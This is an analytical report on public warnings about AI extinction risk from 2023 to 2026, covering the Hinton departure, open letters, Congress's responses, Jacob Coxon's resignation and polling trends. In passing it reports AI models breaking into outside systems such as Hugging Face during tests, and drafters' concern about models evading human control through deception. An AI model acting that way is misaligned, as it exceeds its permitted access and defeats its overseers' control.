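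Hinton gave a public warning but wasn't a whistleblower, since he disclosed no secrets. He said he no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further.

Hinton risked much less by resigning than most insiders would. He was 75, already famous, and didn't need another lab to hire him, so his departure is weak evidence about whether a younger colleague could do the same. But it does show that insiders can hold back out of consideration for a friendly employer, as Hinton did at Google, even when the employer has no apparent wish to silence them.

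It is hard to trace any official decision to Hinton's departure from Google alone. Within a month of it, the US Senate had questioned Altman at a hearing, the British prime minister had met the heads of three labs, and the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement. Hinton's clearest contribution was as the first name on that statement, which he could hardly have signed as a Google employee under the rule he had set himself.

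### What governments did in 2023

ChatGPT's release makes it harder to tell how much influence these warnings had. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by the following January it had an estimated 100 million users. Officials could see that the technology had changed, and their constituents were asking about it. On 11 April 2023, seven weeks before the extinction statement, the US Commerce Department opened a 60-day consultation on audits and risk assessments for tools such as ChatGPT, The Hill reported.

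The pause letter got one direct reply, from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. In April 2023, they wrote that they found some of the letter's claims alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They asked the EU and the United States to convene a summit. They cited the letter by name and had real power over the AI Act, but they were already writing that law when the letter came out.

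Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Her quotation shows that the warning reached the top of the Commission. The statement can't have produced the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. It may have contributed to the panel proposal, but France and Canada had put forward a similar idea in 2018.

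Britain offers the best case that such statements influenced a government, because its government came to put more emphasis on existential risk. A white paper of March 2023 proposed light regulation and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. All three men signed the extinction statement, which appeared on 30 May. Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, a few days before the summit, he quoted the statement in full.

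Sunak cited the warning at the start and at the end, and the summit was about the kind of danger it described. The 28 countries that attended, along with the EU, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But Sunak had heard the same people say much the same thing in private six days before they published the statement, so publishing it may have added little to the effect of that meeting. He also wanted Britain to lead in something after leaving the EU. The insiders' judgement very probably mattered to the summit, but the statement itself may have been mostly a convenient way to quote it.

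US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and civil society groups. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes these meetings to how far lawmakers had fallen behind the technology. The dates fit this explanation, since Schumer announced his effort in mid-April, after the pause letter but before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The later warnings may have influenced what senators discussed, since a December forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no major law.

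President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order doesn't cite any of the open letters or mention extinction, and most of it concerns fraud, discrimination, jobs, privacy and national security. But its definition of the models that mattered most included those that could evade human control through deception, so the fear of losing control had somehow reached the drafters. One of Biden's aides told the Associated Press that the president had also found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

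### A request from the labs' own staff

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, differed from other statements because the labs backed it. The signers wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, with a "real risk" that progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

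According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the idea became official policy at Anthropic on 4 June, nearly two months before the statement, when the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The day after the statement came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

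#### Who signed

Signing stayed open after publication, so the total depends on the date. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signers (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 "verified signatories". The last exact figure is 1,324, on 2 August (Willison, 2026). By 10 September, Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a citizens' petition to Congress, gave the total as nearly 1,400.

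Nearly all the signers seem to have been current staff when they signed. The organisers described every signer as an employee of a frontier AI company and listed people by their current employer, though a few were consultants and some worked at firms that don't train the most capable models. The first-day list had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, together 98% of the total. This time 867 people gave their names, whereas only one current lab employee had done so in the Right to Warn letter two years earlier.

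The employers' approval must explain much of that. An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has signed or her company has helped to write. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on military AI that Anthropic had adopted and their own employers had not. In the letter's early days, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 40 signers from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. Eight times as many OpenAI staff signed the July statement. The subjects were different, so fear may not account for the whole gap. Some fear also remained in July, since 267 of the first-day signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

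More than a thousand signers is still a small part of the workforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the first evening's signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
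| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The Google figure is probably too high, because some of those 199 people worked in other parts of Google. Many employees may not have heard of the statement by that evening, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so a missing signature does not imply disagreement. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers are worried, but we can infer very little from it about what the typical employee thinks.

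#### What they could agree on

The signers disagreed on many points. In the personal comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". One of his colleagues, quoted by thezvi, signed but opposed any stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. Nolan found the statement's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because American AI policy is unsettled.

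thezvi thinks the vagueness was worth it. The drafters asked for preparation and not for action, wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and didn't spell out the existential risk. This let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to slow down. In his view, the drafters could hardly have said more without losing signers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the wording "softpedaling". He objected to the opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed", and compared the signers to engineers who say this of a bridge that might collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean current models that break out of tests or future machines that replace humanity. A senator could read the phrase in the first sense while many signers meant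 the second. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate. It got more people to sign, but it also let legislators decide for themselves what the signers were worried about.

The request depends on a view about why labs race. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. If that is right, a statement can't solve the problem, because a lab that learns its rivals are willing to slow down still gains by racing, so solving it would take an enforceable rule. But perhaps each lab would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would too. Mistrust would then be the obstacle, and it would help a lot if all the labs knew the others were willing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing, saying the statement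 "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In both cases the labs would need a way to check on one another, and nobody has built one.

Three days later, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) took the opposite approach. Dozens of advocacy groups and a number of academics asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face incident immediately. A committee chair could open an investigation without passing a law, and everyone would know whether it had happened. But the groups included no frontier lab, and most of them had long wanted tighter control of technology companies, so Congress learned little about their views from the request.

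### What Congress did with the 2026 statement

On 4 August, Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement by name in *STATEMENT: Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*. He described its request accurately, but he began with the recent break-ins by AI models and used them to call for mandatory rules on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. The signers hadn't asked for any of those rules.

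Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) went further in a letter to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg on 10 August. He quoted the signers' warning about losing control, described their request as "a pause button", and told the three companies to pause AI development now. He also quoted the companies' own promises, including Meta's promise to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. Amodei had signed the statement, which Sanders was now using to argue for something Amodei hadn't proposed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that lawmakers introduced a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill is closer to the 2025 statement than to the 2026 one, but stricter than both, since the 2025 signers had set conditions for lifting their ban.

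Representative Ted Lieu has used the employees' statement, but it can't have caused his bill, which would require labs to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models and would let the government order them to do it. His office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, five days before the employees published their statement. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the published draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he plainly already knew that AI might be dangerous.

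On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), which cites the 1,100 employees in support of his bill and others. The article has no named author and refers to Lieu in the third person, so an outside commentator probably wrote it. Lieu's website also carries other people's writing, such as Guggenheim's newsletter *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026), which covers a statement about lost jobs by more than 200 economists and AI figures.

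When Lieu spoke for himself in an interview that day, he gave the break-ins as the reason for urgency and said of the labs, "We don't slow down how they build their models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The employees were asking for a way to slow that work down. Lieu's opinion piece *AI is already too powerful* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the Hugging Face case, a deleted company database and a poll in which 86% of voters supported the kill switch, but didn't mention the employees. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that he still wanted the bill passed before the new Congress took over.

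The statement's wording may have spread further than its request. On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, who had led the passage of their states' frontier AI laws, called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier of AI development". In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited the incidents but not the employees. They asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework themselves and have outsiders verify it, because they expected governments to be too slow.

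These politicians wanted mandatory rules, an immediate pause, a kill switch and an agreement among the labs. None of them took up the request for an American-backed international effort to develop the tools. The statement reached the second step on the scale from mention to enforcement through Sanders's letter, which used it to support a demand that many of its signers rejected. This is a real drawback of the vague wording, although a more exact request might have lost the senior signers who got politicians to quote the statement.

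The break-ins also make it hard to tell how much of the attention was due to the statement itself. Gottheimer, Sanders and Lieu all cited the break-ins, and would have had plenty to say about AI that August without any letter. As a rough comparison, Jacob Coxon was among the 533 Anthropic employees on the first-day list, and his signature attracted no particular notice. The much blunter warning he gave alone six weeks later got the rapid response from Congress described earlier.

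## Jacob Coxon's resignation and why it spread

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He had done this for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Apart from signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July, he seems to have kept his fears about AI private. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, his resignation announcement was his first post on X, so he can't have had much of an audience there.

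### What Coxon wrote

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Coxon posted seven messages. In the first, he said he had resigned and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He then said AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. In the third message, he claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

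He also explained why such people carry on. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made more likely, but he said preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging other lab researchers to speak up.

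Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told people what to do about the danger. This is a little harsh, since Coxon named two remedies, but he did not say who would enforce either.

Coxon disclosed no document, test result or broken rule, and he named no executive. His remark about private fears came closest to inside information, but outsiders can't verify it, as Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* pointed out. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models.

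### From Tuesday to Sunday

The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his first message, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, endorsed the third message 83 minutes after Coxon posted it, according to timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

The first message got nearly 76 million views overnight and passed 115 million on Wednesday, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. More lab employees agreed with Coxon in public that day. He appeared on CNN that evening, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. On Thursday the count passed 150 million and the first long rebuttals came out.

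*Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026) reported another departure on Saturday. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon's first message had 169 million views by that point.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) probably overstated the audience when it described the posts as seen by 100 million people. That figure is a count of views, and X can count the same person more than once.

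### What his colleagues confirmed

The replies from lab staff mixed two kinds of claim, one about what people at the labs believe and one about the danger itself.

| Person | What lab staff believe | The danger itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | They "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | Over 10% within the next decade; Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
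| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction | It could happen in the next few years |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" | No separate claim |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among her peers | No viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | No claim | He has no figure for extinction, but humanity will need luck at the current pace |
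| Alex Turner, at Google DeepMind until June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | No separate claim |

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about what people believe, but his figure doesn't support Coxon's date. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's date, but Marks didn't attach a probability to it.

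Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. This may be the most informative thing he wrote. He leads the team that would write the plan, so he is in a good position to know, and his claim is about the company's work, whereas most of the other replies were about opinions. It was his own assessment, and he gave no confidential details to support it.

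The people who replied chose to do so, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to contradict him in public. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that many lab employees share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority. He also thinks the labs, especially Anthropic, have a "religious energy" that distorts their employees' judgement. If he is right, agreement among ten colleagues about the danger is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent observers. Lambert has an interest here too, because he supports freely downloadable models and fears that alarm will lead governments to restrict them.

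### Comparison with earlier resignations

Two other safety researchers had left these companies with public warnings. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, and Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, as Global News reported. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the view counts for both.

| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
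|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Best-known words | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | "Gambling with our lives" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 169 million in five days |

Coxon was the most junior of the three, but his post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, so rank doesn't explain the difference.

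#### Personal cost

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Leaving before vesting is a costly signal, meaning that a sincere person is much more willing to do it than an insincere one. If a sincere researcher is ten times as likely as a publicity seeker to leave before vesting, a reader who started at even odds should be about 91% confident that Coxon is sincere. That tells the reader almost nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, since sincere people can be wrong.

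The signal was also weaker than some of the coverage implied. Coxon would have lost the same equity by resigning quietly, because the loss came from leaving in September instead of November. He kept his OpenAI equity, so he still had a stake in one of the two companies he was accusing.

Coxon's financial sacrifice can hardly explain most of the spread. He hadn't mentioned his equity in the thread, and when Axios reported on it on Wednesday, the post already had over 115 million views, about two-thirds of the total it had reached by Sunday. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in 2024 without attracting comparable attention. The news about Coxon's equity probably helped him later, when people began to question his motives.

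#### Confirmation by serving colleagues

paddo thinks the thread went viral because people inside the labs confirmed it, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Hubinger's reply came early enough to have driven most of the views. It got 40 million views of its own by Thursday, more than six times as many as Leike's resignation ever had.

But Hubinger was quoting a post that was already spreading, so he and Coxon each brought readers to the other. Leike also got a public reply from Sam Altman, who said he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. And over 1,100 lab employees had signed on to a shared concern in July, some identified only by their employer, with far less effect. Confirmation doesn't seem to be enough unless the claim being confirmed is more alarming.

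#### Plain wording

Sharma's letter was hard to follow. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reported that he hoped to study poetry and cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism" in his footnotes. Leike wrote plainly, but readers could take his best-known line, about a company's priorities, for an office dispute. Coxon gave a date and said his colleagues thought their work might kill the reader.

The July statement is a useful comparison because it came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and had far more insiders behind it. Its wording was vague enough for people with very different fears to sign, which suggests that bluntness mattered in September. But the 2023 extinction statement was also blunt, and the heads of three labs signed it, so plain words had reached officials before without causing this kind of public alarm.

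#### Timing

In the months before Coxon left, several labs disclosed that their AI models had entered outside systems during tests, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after one such case. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the days at OpenAI just before the resignation. On Thursday 3 September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a big step towards artificial general intelligence. On Sunday, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On Tuesday, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Lambert, Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day.

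Lambert argues that the events of 2026 made people more receptive to Coxon's warning than they had been to earlier ones. Lichtenberg gives more weight to public anger about data centres. That anger barely existed when Hinton and Leike resigned, and it was only just becoming a majority view when Sharma did.

Timing alone doesn't explain why Coxon's resignation spread, either. Pachocki, who was far more senior, published a serious warning two days earlier, amid the same news, but it didn't draw mass attention. His essay was a careful argument about alignment and monitoring by someone who was staying in his job, while Coxon was resigning and wrote about everybody dying.

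#### What the comparison can separate

The evidence is consistent with Coxon's warning having spread because it was blunt and personal, and because recent events had already unsettled its audience. Earlier blunt warnings, such as Hinton's, spread less widely, as did vague or technical warnings from the summer of 2026.

Comparing Coxon's resignation with earlier ones doesn't show which events unsettled people, because the incidents, the new models, the anger over data centres and the approaching share offerings all built up between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Nor does it separate the effect of Coxon's wording from that of Hubinger's endorsement, because the two came within an hour and a half of each other and no earlier resignation had both.

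Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Research on a related process, the information cascade, finds that trivial events often start one, such as an early post crossing a visibility threshold. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 169 million views don't make him more credible than Sharma.

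paddo, borrowing a term from the blogger thezvi, prefers to call the episode a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had been hiding once enough others do so. This suits the lab employees better than it suits the public. Even for them it is only partly right, since hundreds had already signed the July statement under their own names. They had been open about being worried, and in September they became much more open about what worried them.

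### Coxon's tenure and contacts

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from Ian Bremmer, a well-known political scientist, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". But Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo, relaying the Daily Caller, gives a start date in July, implying about two months. Coxon's figure is at least consistent with his statement that he left two months before his equity vested, which at Anthropic happens after six months.

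Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called some of the claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic lies, possibly derived from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. His defense of Coxon is more credible because he thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction.

Coxon's few months at Anthropic were long enough for him to learn what his colleagues feared, and several of them confirmed his account. They gave him little basis for judging how the company would behave under pressure, and his claims about that were mostly predictions. He also worked on making models more capable, not safer, so Hubinger is the better authority on alignment.

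Other critics suspected a campaign. They pointed to the *Journal* exclusive and to three AI policy accounts that had shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the thread. He calls this opportunistic media coordination, considers it normal, and doubts that anyone involved knew how far the thread would go. Hinton had also given his story to a newspaper when he left Google.

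Some people called Coxon a Democratic operative, but Marcus found no real evidence for this. The claim also fits poorly with Curi's (2026) report in *Scoop* that Coxon was due to appear on 15 September with Senator Bernie Sanders and with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

A separate complaint was about money. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that publish warnings about AI. This is a reason to ask who funds a group before treating it as independent. The report doesn't show that anyone paid Coxon, and the coordination has little bearing on whether his colleagues believe what they wrote.

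### The marketing charge

Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people read Hubinger's post as advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) sets out the critics' case that a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which raises its maker's valuation, and that frightened governments may write rules only the biggest companies can afford to follow.

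Marketing is a weak explanation of Coxon's motives. He had given up his Anthropic shares, accused the company of acting irresponsibly, and suggested a ban on its main activity. The charge of a political campaign is also hard to reconcile with the marketing explanation, since a group trying to stop Anthropic would be unlikely to promote it.

The employees who stayed are a harder case because they still own equity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all of his for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well mean it, but saying this is much easier than doing it. The age of these views is better evidence that nobody invented the fear for this share offering. As Axios noted, influential figures in AI, including Amodei, had given similar odds before, and many signers of the July statement had held their views for years. Someone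 could still have chosen a convenient moment to air the fear, but in this case Coxon chose the moment.

Amodei's agreement deserves more suspicion. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. Anthropic's official response was a stock statement about its strong safeguards. A firm trying to use fear as marketing would be unlikely to respond that way, though the statement committed Anthropic to nothing.

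A company could show that it is sincere by supporting rules that bind it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

Marcus, by contrast, believes that a decade of talk about doom has made the labs richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone raised the alarm. This could happen even if everyone raising it is sincere. The claim is hard to test, though, because investors were also watching the models improve.

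### What a 10% estimate can express

Several critics objected to the number itself. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. He takes the exposure to be everyone alive and all their descendants, but argues that "AI" is too vague a hazard for anyone to say how likely it is. He also mocks Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", asking what could be similarly bad.

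Defenders reply that a 10% estimate expresses deep uncertainty. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that controlling superintelligence will be fairly easy and, if so, a 1% risk of extinction. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be very hard and, if so, a 50% risk. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. That figure mostly reflects her uncertainty about which case she is in, since she doesn't believe the risk is about 10% in either.

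This reply concedes part of Benthall's point, because the estimate measures her state of mind rather than a well-understood hazard. That doesn't make the danger small, since she would have to be about 98% certain that control is easy even to get her estimate below 2%. Critics can dispute the 50% figure instead. Marcus says that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and that Coxon hadn't tried to give one. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he wants people to debate biological risks and attacks on critical infrastructure, which he thinks the argument about extinction is crowding out.

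## What polls show about public concern

Jacob Coxon's first message had 169 million views, but views don't show that anyone became more worried. Polls are better evidence if the same pollster asked the same question before and after the message. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, and that most surveys describe a single moment.

### What repeated questions show

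In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question since. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
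| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern slipped in YouGov's November 2023 poll and was lowest in the December 2024 reading, which MarketingProfs reported. By spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found it back within a point of where it had started, so concern rose steeply from 2024 but not from 2023.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures leave out moderates, so they don't give a national total. They also can't show when liberals' views changed during the roughly three years between the polls.

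Quinnipiac University, which phones randomly chosen numbers, has a shorter series on a broader question. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% in a new poll published on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure got the headline, but the March release had no matching question, so the two polls can't be used to tell whether this concern had risen.

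In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a trend in the same direction. YouGov published the article in response to a week of warnings about AI, but it is unclear how much those warnings contributed to the trend.

### When a change is real

In June 2025, YouGov (2025) reported that the share of respondents concerned about AI ending the human race had risen to 43%, from 37% in March. Some of that difference may be due to chance in who answered. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for a poll of about 1,100 people, meaning that about 95 in 100 such polls should fall within 3.8 points of the true figure. This margin is larger than the roughly 3 points for a purely random sample of that size because YouGov gives some answers more weight to make the sample resemble the population.

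A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because one could be too low and the other too high. If the March sample was about the same size as June's, the margin for the change is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points. The reported rise of 6 points is just above that margin. The unrounded rise might be within it, since 37.4% and 42.6% would also be reported as 37% and 43% but are only 5.2 points apart.

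The same article reported two rises of 7 points, which do pass that test: more people expected AI to affect society negatively, and more people distrusted it to provide accurate information. The share who were very concerned also rose by exactly 5 points for each of four particular effects, such as deepfakes. None of those four rises is convincing alone, and together they may be no more convincing, because the same people answered all the questions and one slightly more anxious sample could produce all four.

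The rise from 36% in December 2024 to 45% in April 2026 easily exceeds the margin of error, as does the 11-point rise Quinnipiac found in the year to March 2026. The 2-point fall Quinnipiac found by September is well within the margin.

A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, and they may differ from people who answer a call from Quinnipiac in ways the margin does not measure. Comparing one pollster's results over time is therefore safer than comparing results from different pollsters.

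### How the wording changes the answer

A few days after its first poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people how concerned they were about AI ending humanity and how likely they thought it was. In August 2025, it asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list (YouGov, 2025). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine The Argument that also used the word "likely".

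| What people said about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely to end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Likely to make humanity extinct | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| One of the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

The 16% is low because respondents could pick only three causes, whereas people can be concerned about any number. Fear had not collapsed by 2025, since 43% of a similar sample had told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned. In the April 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, but only 2% picked it in August 2025. The drop for AI was proportionally smaller, but AI still came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

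"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may think they are being asked how likely the disaster is, and others how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably say she is very concerned.

People also seem to use "likely" loosely. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov survey for Yahoo under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible, although both outcomes are possible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still do terrible damage.

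Naming a cause can raise concern too. In April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov found a similar gap in early 2026, when 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and, a few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. These gaps are small, but people with settled estimates of the danger would be at least as concerned about the broader category as about AI alone.

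Some changes in wording don't matter. YouGov's first poll asked the extinction question after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people. The second poll changed the order and got 46% again.

### The polls of September 2026

A poll published after a warning may measure opinion from before it. On Wednesday 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, the progressive firm Data for Progress released a poll in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams presented the result alongside the whistleblowers' warnings but didn't report when the interviews took place. Coxon had posted in the evening, and although a firm could interview that many people overnight, the proposal had been public since the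 week before, so Data for Progress had probably done most or all of its interviews before he posted.

A poll that the firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September certainly came afterwards. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 63% of the 2,064 adults polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Without the 26% who called the risk moderate, the figure falls to 37%, made up of 20% who called it significant and 17% who thought it almost certain.

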